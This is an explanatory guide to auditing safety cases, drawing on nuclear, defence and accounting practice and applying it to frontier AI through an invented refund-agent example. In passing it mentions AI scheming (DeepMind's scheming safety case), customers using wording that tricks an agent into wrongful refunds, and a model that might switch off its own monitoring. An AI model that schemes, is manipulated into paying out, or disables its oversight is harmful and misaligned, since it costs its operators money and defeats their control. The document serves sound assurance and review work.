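# Auditing Safety Cases: How Reviewers Judge Whether a Safety Argument Is Credible

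## What a safety case is and what it means to audit one

A safety case is an organised argument in which the developer or operator of a system uses evidence to justify the claim that it is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Safety cases developed in British nuclear power and spread to oil platforms, railways and defence equipment. Companies that build the most capable AI models now write them too, or write documents that serve part of the same purpose. In an audit, someone other than the author examines the safety case and states an opinion on it. The people waiting for that opinion usually have to decide whether to build, buy, license or release the system.

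### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In one illustration, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

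The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation defines the terms its inspectors use in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false, for instance that nuclear fuel will keep its radioactive products contained in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. Evidence is the facts offered to support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, along with the assumptions it needs. Test reports with no stated claim are not a safety case, and the regulator tells inspectors to be wary of documents that offer arguments and evidence without a clear overall claim.

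An author breaks a large claim into smaller ones that together should amount to it. The guide lists several ways to do this. The author can restate a claim more precisely, swap it for an equivalent one, divide it into parts, or calculate it from contributing values. The process ends when each claim is small enough for evidence to support it directly. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

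### From reactors to AI models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators were moving from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and leaving operators to show how their plant met them, on the theory that operators know their technology best and that rule books lag behind it. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into Defence Standard 00-56, the source of the most widely cited definition.

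The spread of safety cases is better documented than their benefits. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopted it because it seemed sensible, not because there was conclusive evidence that it worked.

AI developers began using safety cases only recently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, the company policies that govern how they handle risks from their models, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose and serve in part as safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*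 that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or release.

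Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, doubt that AI developers have adopted much of the safety case beyond its name. In aerospace or nuclear work, the safety case begins with the design and lasts until the operator scraps the system. They argue that most of the AI literature covers only whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and treats it as safe when the developer's tests find nothing alarming. An aircraft is safe because of engineering choices made over years of development, and a test flight without a crash is only one step in showing that. OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this criticism because it applies during training, but it does not cover design choices made before training starts.

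### An invented example: the refund agent

The following case is invented, and simple enough to check by hand. A retailer lets an AI agent, a language model that can operate the firm's payment system, issue refunds to customers without a member of staff approving each one. The retailer's top claim is that the agent will not wrongly pay out more than £10,000 in a month. Three claims support it:

- No single refund exceeds £100.
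- The agent issues at most 5,000 refunds a month.
- At most 1% of the refunds are wrong.

The argument is a calculation. One per cent of 5,000 refunds is 50 wrong refunds, and each costs at most £100:

5,000 × 1% × £100 = £5,000

That is half the limit. The estimate is also conservative, because it counts every wrong refund as the full £100 when many would be smaller.

The arithmetic is correct, so the case depends on its three inputs, which do not carry equal weight. With the cap and the monthly ceiling alone, the worst month would cost 5,000 × £100 = £500,000. The claim about errors cuts that figure a hundredfold, to £5,000. If the other two claims hold, the argument fails once the error rate exceeds 2%, double the claimed rate, because the worst case then exceeds £10,000.

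The evidence also differs in kind. The retailer can point to a setting in its payment software that rejects any refund over £100, and can show the software rejecting one. The monthly ceiling might rest on a similar hard limit, or only on last year's records, which show how many refunds customers asked for but not how many they could ask for. No setting determines the error rate, so staff have to estimate it by rechecking a sample of past refunds.

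A safety case also has to define its terms. Suppose a customer is owed £40 and the agent pays £60. The retailer has to decide whether that counts as a wrong refund, and whether the loss is £20 or £60. This case does not cover the harm to customers when an agent unfairly refuses refunds. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". It defines the pump by a design document, routine use by treatment guidelines, and "adequately safe" by a rule that the makers have reduced every hazard as low as is reasonably practicable.

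### Why the author's word is not enough

The retailer's engineers know the agent better than any visitor will, but they are badly placed to judge their own case. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached and overlooking evidence against it, and a document meant to show that a system is safe invites it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has pressed this criticism hardest. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, count confirmation bias among the credible objections to them, while rejecting others as based on false premises. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of the bias is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to produce.

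Even an honest engineer who expects an error rate below 1% will tend to read a doubtful refund as a correct one, and will stop looking once the figure comes out right. Writing the safety case after finishing the system makes this worse. Hawkins points out that by then the team is under more pressure to show that the system is safe and has little chance left to change the design.

Commercial interest would be a problem even if the engineers were free of bias. The retailer built the agent to save on staff costs, and a finding that the agent errs too often delays those savings. AI developers face stronger pressure of the same kind. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) write that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can both weaken a developer's argument about its own model. They reviewed DeepMind's safety case with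 little help from the company and found concerns that, in their judgement, materially affect how far the case applies.

Authors can partly counter the bias themselves. Hawkins's method requires them to stop after each layer of the argument and search for reasons it might be wrong before building the next. It still includes a separate stage of independent review, which may recur several times during development. Self-criticism can find weaknesses that the authors are able to imagine, but it does little to find those they have a stake in missing.

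### The independent assessor

The role of the outside examiner took its modern form in British defence. According to Froome (2005), *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, the requirement first appeared in 1991, in an interim version of Defence Standard 00-56. The safety consultancy Adelard drafted the standard under contract to the Ministry of Defence's submarine directorate, and its principal authors were Froome and Robin Bloomfield. Both drew on what they had seen during the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. The state electricity company, the Central Electricity Generating Board, had a health and safety department that scrutinised safety independently of the operating side, up to board level, and also dealt with the nuclear regulator. Defence had no statutory safety regulator, and the new role was meant to provide independent scrutiny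 and some of a regulator's function.

The drafters called this person the independent safety assessor, but late in the drafting the steering committee changed the title to independent safety auditor. Froome writes that the change has caused confusion over the scope of the job ever since. Many people expect an auditor to check that an organisation followed its procedures, whereas the drafters had wanted someone to judge whether the equipment was safe. Froome helped write the standard and works in the trade, so the account is first-hand but comes from someone with a stake in the matter.

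Later documents confirm the confusion. DE&S (2011), the Ministry of Defence's procurement arm, published guidance after an internal review found the role inconsistent from project to project. The guidance treats "auditor" and "assessor" as essentially the same job. It advises against the abbreviation ISA because some people also used it for an independent safety adviser, whose work is different. It notes an exception in the ministry's own nuclear work, where the auditor checks only processes and separate teams carry out the assessment, even though the nuclear field inspired the broad reading of the role.

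There was less doubt about the assessor's authority. The assessor gives an opinion but has no veto. The project team keeps full responsibility for safety and may overrule the assessor, though DE&S expects the team to record a robust justification when it does.

### Audit, assessment and advice

To clear up the confusion, Froome sorted the work by what the examiner does. A conformance audit checks whether an organisation did what its plans or rules require. For the refund agent, the auditor would check whether staff rechecked as many refunds as the test plan specifies and whether the right manager signed the results. An assessment checks whether the safety argument is complete and correct. The assessor would check whether the £100 limit is built into the payment software or only written in the agent's instructions, which a persuasive customer might get it to ignore. The assessor might also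 recheck a fresh sample of refunds. Advice is help with improving the case.

Froome defines safety audit broadly, as whatever activities allow an expert and independent opinion on the safety of the system, and expects document review and separate analysis to make up most of the work. If the assessor judges a contractor's failure data essential to the argument, Froome holds that the contractor may not withhold it on the ground that analysing data is not part of an audit. The ISA Working Group, drawn from British engineering institutions, reached much the same position in *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), which describes assessment as forming a judgement and auditing for conformance as one way to gather evidence for it.

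This matters because safety is a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it. Suppose the retailer's staff recheck 500 refunds a month, exactly as the plan requires, but the plan samples only refunds under £20, where mistakes are rare. A conformance audit would find nothing wrong. Yet the true error rate across all refunds could be 5%, and the worst case would then be 5,000 × 5% × £100 = £25,000, two and a half times the limit. Conversely, a retailer with chaotic records may have an agent that hardly ever errs.

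Froome accepts that good processes help produce the evidence behind a judgement, and Feakins and colleagues would give the history of a system's development far more room than AI safety cases now do. A record of careful work is evidence, but someone has to argue from it to a conclusion about how the system behaves. Buhl and colleagues apply the same rule to AI developers. A company that shows it followed its own safety framework still has to explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, including why the thresholds are set where they are.

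Giving advice is awkward because the people an assessor criticises want to know what would satisfy the assessor. Contractors sometimes ask the assessor to rewrite the weak passages. Froome says the assessor should decline, because anyone who rewrites part of an argument comes to own it and can no longer judge it from outside. General advice is acceptable, and so is explaining why a passage fails or pointing to published guidance. Froome's test is that advice should not be specific to the project and should help the project make its own decision. An assessor could tell the retailer that a sample ought to represent all refunds, but somebody else would have to design the new sample. Rules on independence also govern much else in the relationship.

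### What it means to call a safety case credible

The ISA Working Group expects an assessor to examine enough evidence to state clearly that the system meets its safety requirements, or will meet them. Outside reviewers of AI models can rarely do this, because they may see only the published document or have only a few weeks, and the system may change soon after they finish. They can often reach a credibility judgement, which is a finding that the argument is coherent, that it is backed by evidence, and that their checks did not refute it. This is weaker than a finding that the system is safe. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between reasonable assurance and limited assurance, the lower level, at which they say only that they found nothing to suggest a claim is wrong.

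Part of the gap would remain even with unlimited access. As Hawkins explains, safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. The refund agent's arithmetic is deductive, but the 1% figure comes from a sample of past refunds and may not hold if next month's customers are cleverer or the retailer switches to a new model. A reviewer could confirm the sum, test the cap, recheck the sample, and look for specific reasons why each claim might fail (engineers call these defeaters). If none held, the reviewer could properly call the case credible, and the agent might still lose £12,000 in March. Anyone who commissions or relies on such a review therefore needs to know what a reviewer must check before calling a case credible, and which decisions that judgment can support.

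## Planning the audit: scope, criteria and depth

Reviewers who open a safety case without a plan tend to follow the author's order and look hardest at the parts where the author wrote most. They therefore decide five things first: which decision the safety case supports, which system and setting it covers, what counts as acceptable, how long the case stays valid, and how closely to examine it. They may revise these answers as they learn more, but they need initial answers before the author's conclusions start to seem natural.

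### The decision and the system

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to establish why they are assessing a submission before they begin. Usually an operator wants permission to start, change or stop something, and the inspector's findings have to relate to that request. The decision affects how much evidence is enough. If the retailer in the refund example wants to try the agent for a month while a clerk watches every payment, a rough estimate of the error rate will do. If it wants to remove the clerk, it needs much stronger evidence.

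The reviewer then checks that the safety case covers everything the decision covers. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, says a case should state its boundaries and any limits on its validity, including time periods and assumptions. For example, if a retailer's case assumes that customers type their requests into a web form, it does not cover an agent that also answers the telephone. A case for an AI model must also cover the software around the model, such as the tools it can operate and the monitoring meant to catch its mistakes, because changing either can change the risk even if the model stays the same.

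Dallas warns that a submission sometimes describes an intended state that the plant never quite reaches, and advises inspectors to check the plant itself. Reviewers can also miss problems that fall between their specialties, when each assumes that another is covering them. For example, one reviewer of an AI developer might test the model and another the company's computer security, while neither checks whether the model could switch off its own monitoring.

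### What counts as acceptable

Nuclear inspectors start from numerical risk levels. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets the unacceptable level for an individual's risk of death from accidents at above 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in 1 million, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, provided the estimate is credible. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the two levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. These levels do not decide a case, and ONR notes that they have "no legal status". The law requires operators to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which inspectors judge largely by comparing a plant with practices ONR has already accepted as good.

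Accountants have a more general standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued for audits of claims other than historical financial information. It requires auditors to measure a claim against suitable criteria. Suitable criteria are relevant, meaning they bear on the decision readers face, and complete, meaning they leave out nothing that would change that decision. They are also reliable, so that different auditors reach roughly the same answer, neutral, so that they do not favour the result somebody wants, and understandable, so that they mean the same thing to the reader as to the auditor.

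The refund agent shows why an auditor needs criteria in advance. Suppose staff recheck 500 refunds and find three that went to customers who were owed nothing and four that were too large. If only the first three count as errors, the error rate is 0.6%, which is within the claimed 1%. If the overpayments count too, the rate is 1.4% and the claim fails. If the auditor defines an error before the recheck, neither side can choose the definition that suits it after seeing the count.

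*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes a way to bring this discipline to AI. In its "criterion audit", an independent outsider decides whether a system meets a law or standard, using public criteria precise enough that each has a clear answer. The paper also recommends accredited auditors and at least partial publication of the results. Auditors can test the system themselves, which is called direct assessment, or check the quality and truth of what the company submits from its own testing, which is called indirect verification. With the refund agent, direct assessment would mean drawing and rechecking a fresh sample of refunds. Indirect verification would mean examining how the staff drew theirs, and perhaps watching them repeat the calculation. According to the paper, direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification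 is more efficient for large companies.

Lam and colleagues applied the idea to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. The law requires little beyond a statistical comparison of how the tool treats different groups of candidates. Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment, including one that the company must have someone accountable for bias who has real influence over changes to the product. They present the framework as an early proposal and list its weaknesses, including that companies can shop for a lenient auditor and that AI auditing has no agreed scale of verdicts. New York requires an audit within the past year and a public summary, but it does not require the tool to pass. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits.

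The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, was a larger trial of assurance-style auditing. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, also writing from BABL AI, reports that the European Commission modelled its audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance, the higher level. The big accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had followed its stated policies, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any criteria for doing so. Each firm built its own criteria from the text of the law and from in-house rules about how much evidence was enough. Brown has a commercial reason to praise the framework, so the admission about missing criteria is more persuasive than the rest of the account.

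The gap is widest for the most capable AI models, for which nobody has agreed what "safe enough" means. Brown writes that safety criteria for generative systems are not yet standardised. Buhl and colleagues mention a probability of one in ten million a year, which matches the level below which ONR gives little further attention to accidents that kill 100, but they offer it only as an illustration. A developer's own safety framework may contain thresholds, but an auditor who adopts them unexamined lets the developer choose the standard it is judged by. Reviewers therefore supply their own criteria, as Barrett and colleagues did when they chose a harm threshold for DeepMind's scheming safety case.

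A reader could reasonably object that this criterion produces an opinion and not an audit. Two reviewers with different thresholds can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, so the criterion is not reliable. The word "audit" will also lead readers to assume the reviewer measured the case against a shared standard. Lam and colleagues also warn of "audit-washing", where an audit distracts people from the harms it was meant to prevent.

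Much of a safety case does not depend on the threshold. An auditor who thinks a threshold of £10,000 a month is far too generous can still discover that the retailer sampled only small refunds. ISAE 3000 also allows criteria developed for a single audit, but the auditor then has more responsibility for judging whether they are suitable. Brown points out that environmental and sustainability auditing needed similar development before maturing. Nuclear inspectors also exercise judgement, although they can rely on decades of accepted practice that AI reviewers lack.

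Findings about a safety case's reasoning and evidence can often meet the accountants' tests today, but a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable usually cannot. A reviewer who makes that finding should set the risk threshold before seeing the results, publish it, and say whether the finding would still hold if the threshold were ten times stricter.

### How long the case stays valid

Nuclear operators periodically review their safety cases in full, and ONR expects no more than ten years between reviews unless the operator can robustly justify a longer gap. Operators can bring a review forward when experience at this or another plant casts doubt on the case, when standards change, or when the plant enters a new stage of its life. Between reviews they update the case as the plant changes.

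A ten-year interval suits a reactor, but an AI developer may replace a model within months and can change its instructions in an afternoon. An expiry date therefore matters less than a list of events that end the case's validity. For the refund agent, the list would include a switch to a new model and a rise in the £100 cap. It should also include events outside the retailer's control, such as customers sharing wording that gets the agent to pay. Without a list, the developer alone decides, after the change, whether the old verdict covers the new system.

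The verdict also applies to one version of the safety case. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) treats work on drafts as preparation and limits the assessor's opinion to the final version.

### How hard to look

Under the ISA Working Group's principle of proportionality, the rigour of an assessment should match the "safety risk addressed". This combines the likelihood that the safety case contains errors that matter for safety with the greatest risk that the system could pose, not the risk that the safety case claims. The Working Group gives the hypothetical example of a safety case that claims a very low risk only because it contains major errors, when the real risk is very large. A reviewer who trusted the claimed figure would assess the case less rigorously and might miss those errors.

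According to the refund agent's safety case, the worst monthly loss is £5,000. If the claim about errors is wrong, the loss could reach £500,000, or more if the monthly ceiling is also not a hard limit. The auditor should plan for these larger losses.

The Working Group suggests judging how likely errors are from the novelty and complexity of the system, the strength of its regulation and the quality of the team's earlier safety cases. Inexperienced teams make mistakes because the work is unfamiliar, but experienced teams can also make them through complacency. To judge the possible harm, reviewers consider how severe an accident could be and whether protection depends on safeguards that must act at the right moment, such as alarms, or on ones that are always in place, such as thick walls. The most capable AI models do badly on most of these factors because they are new and complex, their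 regulation is young, and many of their safeguards have to act at the right moment.

Taken literally, proportionality would then require the most rigorous methods everywhere, which few reviewers have the resources for. The ISA Working Group lets rigour vary within a single case, so a part that could kill many people gets more scrutiny than one that could cause only minor injuries. Financial auditors formalise a similar trade-off in the audit risk model, which ties the amount of checking to the chance that the accounts are wrong.

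Rigour depends partly on coverage, which is how many strands of the argument the audit examines, and depth, which is how far it follows each one. For the refund agent, full coverage means examining the cap, the ceiling and the error rate. The auditor might stop at the summary figure for the error rate, go on to the sampling plan, or read the customers' messages. Full coverage suits complex, novel or dangerous systems, while a selection of strands may be enough for a modest variant of an established one. If a safety case does not go as deep as the reviewer needs, the ISA Working Group counts that as a weakness in the case, not a reason for a shallower audit. By the same rule, publishing only a summary does not justify a lighter audit of an AI developer's safety case.

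Rigour also depends on method. The Working Group pairs lighter and heavier ways of examining each part of a case, of which these are the main ones:

| Part of the case | Lighter method | Heavier method |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Credibility check | Completeness and correctness analysis |
| Documents | Credibility check | Structured reading by several reviewers |
| Calculations | Judge whether the result is plausible | Repeat them, try another method, vary the inputs |
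| Evidence | Judge whether it is plausible | Compare it with independent data |
| Tests | Judge whether the results are plausible | Examine their relevance, coverage, method and conduct |
| List of hazards | Informal review | Structured search for gaps and mistakes |
| Safeguards | Confirm that they exist for selected hazards | Analyse the argument and evidence for every hazard |

The two methods for arguments can give very different results. The guidance doesn't define "credibility check", but a reviewer doing one would presumably read the retailer's argument, see that the figures in the three claims multiply to £5,000, and find it sensible. Completeness and correctness analysis would include checking whether the three claims cover every way the agent can lose money. It might reveal that the agent can also issue gift vouchers, which do not pass through the payment software and so are not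 subject to the £100 cap.

The word "credible" can mislead because a reviewer can call a safety case credible after either level of work. Readers should therefore find out which level of work the reviewer did.

### How nuclear reviewers sample

A British nuclear safety case usually gets two independent reviews, first by the operator's own peer reviewers, who took no part in writing it, and then by ONR's inspectors. In *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), ONR asks operators to classify each case by its hazard, allowing for the possibility that the work behind it is badly conceived or executed, and to match the review to the class. This is consistent with the Working Group's rule of planning for the risk if the case is wrong. Operators typically approve the documents in a case one by one, each with its own independent review. ONR warns that every document can pass without anyone checking that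 together they make a usable case.

Inspectors examine selected parts of a submission in depth. Dallas considers it seldom possible or necessary to assess the whole. An inspector surveys the top-level claims, then samples mostly where significance, novelty or uncertainty is high, with a few samples from elsewhere. One favoured technique is the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector follows a narrow topic through each layer of references down to the underlying data. When time is short, inspectors should take fewer samples but examine each in the same depth. With the refund agent, that would mean tracing four refunds from the monthly total back to the customers' original messages rather than skimming four hundred.

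Dallas thinks three or four samples are enough for most inspections of a plant. If half the strands in a safety case share a weakness, four random samples will all miss it one time in sixteen. If only one strand in twenty has it, they will all miss it about four times in five. A few samples will therefore usually reveal habitual poor work but can easily miss a single fatal mistake. Inspectors improve the odds by choosing the samples themselves and concentrating on the riskiest areas. When they find a weakness, they presume that it is not isolated and take further samples to look for that weakness alone.

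The inspectors' sampling relies on the peer reviewers' broader work. ONR advises inspectors to read what the operator's reviewers found, and to treat a serious fault those reviewers missed as a sign that the operator's whole process needs attention. If faults persist, inspectors make the next inspection broader and deeper. An outside reviewer who wants to sample an AI safety case in the same way first needs to find out whether anyone independent has read all of it.

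Sampling the text will not reliably reveal what the author left out, and Dallas says omissions are often the most serious failings. To catch them, inspectors can list the topics the submission should address and the standards that apply before reading much of it, then read it against that list. Reviewers of AI systems have less established practice to draw on, but even a rough list helps. An auditor who had listed every way the refund agent could give away money before opening the retailer's safety case would have looked for the gift vouchers.

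## Checking the reasoning

A safety case can contain accurate test results and still fail, because the results may not support its conclusion. To check the reasoning, reviewers assume for the moment that the evidence is sound and ask whether the claims would follow from it. They need little more than the document itself, so outsiders who cannot see a developer's data can do much of this part of an audit.

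### The staged review

Many engineers draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram explains how the author divides a claim into smaller ones, and a circle points to evidence. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation, maintains the notation, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a review procedure that the safety researcher Tim Kelly published in 2007. The procedure's four steps also work on an argument written in prose, once the reviewer has redrawn it as a diagram.

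The reviewer first has to understand the argument by identifying its claims, assumptions and evidence, and the links between them. SCSC complains that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument in the text, and then end up commenting on presentation. For a prose document, it recommends highlighting each element in colour, working out the links, and drawing the result. If the retailer's case for its refund agent were a twenty-page memo, the reviewer might find the ceiling of 5,000 refunds only in an appendix about staffing.

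Reviewers next check that the argument is well formed, looking for structural errors without yet judging the content. The memo might support its claimed 1% error rate by stating that the agent seldom makes mistakes, which is circular because it only restates the claim. The memo might also attach a security test of the payment software without connecting it to any claim. A reviewer can spot both faults without knowing anything about retail, and SCSC suggests that software could do some of these checks.

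In the third step, expressive sufficiency, the reviewer asks whether the author has written down enough for a reader to follow the argument. SCSC gives the example of a factory press whose makers claim it is safe because a cage surrounds the motor and drive belts. The reader has to guess why a cage makes the whole press safe. The argument becomes clear when the author adds that the makers have dealt with every known hazard, and that one of those hazards is an operator's hands getting caught in the belts. In the refund case, the author would need to say whether a month means a calendar month or any thirty days.

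In the final step, criticism and defeat, the reviewer asks whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion. This step takes the most effort and the most knowledge of the system.

SCSC advises reviewers to stop when a step exposes a problem that would spread into the later ones, because expert criticism of an unfinished argument is mostly wasted and an unclear argument can look like a weak one. Suppose the memo never defines a wrong refund. A reviewer who continues might count overpayments as errors and report that the claim is false, and the retailer might then reply that it never meant to include them. Asking the retailer at the third step would have settled the matter in a day.

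A reviewer of a published AI safety case may have nobody to ask about an ambiguous passage. It then seems better to state the most reasonable reading, review that, and list the ambiguity as a flaw. If another reasonable reading would change the verdict, readers need to know that too.

### Six tests of an inference

For the criticism step, SCSC lists six attributes that determine whether premises are sufficient for a conclusion. The reviewer can turn each attribute into a question to ask about every step of the argument.

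| Test | Question | A failure in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the claims and evidence cover everything the conclusion covers? | The conclusion concerns all wrong payments, but no claim deals with gift vouchers |
| Dependency | Are strands that seem to back each other up truly independent? | Staff and an automated checker both rely on the same faulty delivery records |
| Definition | Does the case set its conditions too narrowly or too loosely? | The case excludes December, when the agent will be busiest |
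| Directness | Does the support bear on the conclusion itself? | The retailer shows that its engineers followed a good testing procedure, but not how often the agent errs |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this system and this claim? | Staff measured the error rate on the previous model |
| Robustness | Would the conclusion survive small changes in the evidence? | With an error rate of 1.9%, the case would pass with only £500 to spare |

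The dependency test also exposes a problem in the retailer's arithmetic, which treats the number of refunds and the error rate as independent. Suppose the ceiling of 5,000 refunds is only last year's figure. If refunds rise to 8,000 and the error rate stays at 1%, the worst case is £8,000. If the error rate rises to 1.8% and refunds stay at 5,000, it is £9,000. Both are within the limit. But a trick that spreads among customers would raise refunds and the error rate together, making the worst case 8,000 × 1.8% × £100 = £14,400, which is over the limit.

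A larger margin does not always make an argument more robust. SCSC notes that a pessimistic estimate that only just passes may be more persuasive than an optimistic one that passes easily. The retailer could replace the £100 in its calculation with the average wrong refund, say £30, and report a worst case of £1,500 instead of £5,000. But the lower figure depends on the average staying at £30, and anyone who sets out to cheat the agent will ask for the full £100.

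SCSC advises reviewers to name the test that an argument fails, because an author can act on "lack of coverage" more easily than on "insufficient argument". The tests give reviewers questions but not the knowledge to answer them, so a reviewer who has never heard of the gift vouchers will pass the refund case on coverage.

### Rebuttal and undercutting

Defeaters are reasons why part of an argument may fail, and they come in two main kinds. One kind, a rebuttal, is evidence for the opposite claim. For example, the retailer claims that no single refund exceeds £100, but the reviewer finds a bank record of a £140 refund that the agent issued in May.

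An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises, even if the premises are true. In SCSC's example, an observer sees a car travelling at 80 miles an hour and concludes that the driver is breaking the speed limit. The speed is correct, but the car is on a private road. For the refund agent, suppose that staff recheck a representative sample of 500 refunds, find four wrong, and conclude that the agent errs less than 1% of the time. The reviewer then learns that staff worked from the same chat transcripts the agent had seen, so a customer who lied convincingly about a missing parcel would have fooled both. The count of four is still correct, but it no longer supports the conclusion, because the agent may have made errors that staff could not detect.

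The £140 refund proves a claim false, so the retailer has to change the system or the claim. The transcript problem only leaves the error rate unknown. The rate might well be below 1%, and the retailer could find out by comparing the refunds with the courier's records. A reviewer who reports an undercutting defeater, such as the transcript problem, as a rebuttal overstates the finding.

The meanings of these terms vary. SCSC admits that two chapters of its own standard use them differently, and *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also counts a mere shortage of evidence as undercutting. Reviewers do better to describe the defeater than to rely on its label.

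Reviewers also have to decide how far a successful challenge weakens the rest of the argument. If the author answers the challenge, the claim stands again. If the challenge holds, SCSC leaves its effect on the higher claims to expert judgement, and much depends on how the claims combine. In one of its examples, a top claim has support from the product, the process and experience in the field, so losing the field evidence weakens the claim but does not defeat it. The refund argument is more fragile because its three claims multiply together, so it would fail without the claim about errors.

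SCSC also warns reviewers to use undercutting sparingly. Someone can always imagine circumstances in which a safety argument's premises are true but its conclusion is false, and a reviewer who raises all of them is asking for a proof that no engineer can supply.

### Arguing the opposite

A list of separate defeaters can make a safety case look merely untidy. To find out whether the flaws add up to danger, a reviewer can build a counter-case. Bloomfield and Rushby define it as an assurance case for the negation of the top claim, though reviewers also use the word for an argument that the safety case does not establish its conclusion. Against the refund agent, the top claim would be that in some month the agent will wrongly pay out more than £10,000. Three claims would support it:

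- Some form of words gets the agent to refund £100 that it does not owe.
- At least 101 people will use those words in the same month.
- Staff will not notice until the money has gone.

The reviewer can test the first claim by trying to trick the agent, and the third by asking when staff do their rechecks. If they recheck only at the end of the month, the third claim is probably true. The number in the second claim is the most useful result of the exercise. A crowd of 101 would account for about 2% of the month's refunds, which is far less alarming than the £500,000 month but far more likely.

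A counter-case needs the same scrutiny as the original, since a determined critic can build one from a series of unlikely events. If the reviewer fails to build a convincing counter-case, that counts in the system's favour only to the extent that the reviewer tried hard and knew where to look. Barrett and colleagues used counter-cases in their review of DeepMind's scheming safety case.

Reviewers can also build a separate argument around a concern of their own. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, tried this with documents that a reactor vendor had submitted to the US nuclear regulator. Working with an experienced assessor, they started from the claim that no credible failure in the instruments feeding the emergency shutdown system would make that system miss a shutdown because of its own design. No applicant would put that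 claim at the top of a safety case, but it helps reviewers check whether the parts that applicants argue separately connect, such as whether the requirements are safe and whether the equipment meets them. The paper describes one partial case study and doesn't compare the method with ordinary review, so it supports the method's logic more than its effectiveness.

The same method works on the refund agent, where a reviewer might start from the claim that no single customer can wrongly obtain more than £100. The retailer's case limits the size of each refund and the number of refunds in a month, but not the number one customer can receive.

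Authors can build doubt into the safety case from the beginning by using eliminative argumentation. They write down reasons to doubt each claim, called defeaters, and then remove them one at a time with further argument or evidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, trace the method to the idea that confidence grows as people list reasons for doubt and resolve them. Proponents of the method record progress as a count, so a case with six of eight defeaters resolved scores 6|8. This score is not a probability of 75%, and trivial and fatal doubts count equally towards it.

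Researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater strengthens a safety argument. Some hold that answering a doubt only returns the argument to where it stood before. Others give the author some credit for having looked for problems and dealt with them. Credit seems justified when the search could have uncovered a real fault, but not when the author raised only doubts that were easy to answer. Some practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that authors can reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then resolve it, which makes a case look better tested than it is.

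### The Assurance 2.0 standard

Robin Bloomfield, who helped write the original British defence standard, and the computer scientist John Rushby propose Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing and judging these arguments. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the claims guarantee the conclusion. This usually requires adding a side claim. The refund argument becomes deductive if the retailer adds that the agent cannot pay out money except through the payment software. Someone then has to look for evidence for that claim, and discovers the gift vouchers.

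In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon points out that making a safety argument deductive does not make the case more certain. A typical safety argument runs from an adequate search for hazards to the conclusion that all hazards are under control. An author can make it deductive by changing the premise to say that the search found every hazard, but this only moves the uncertainty from the inference into the premise. The change can still help reviewers, because they now know which premise to challenge.

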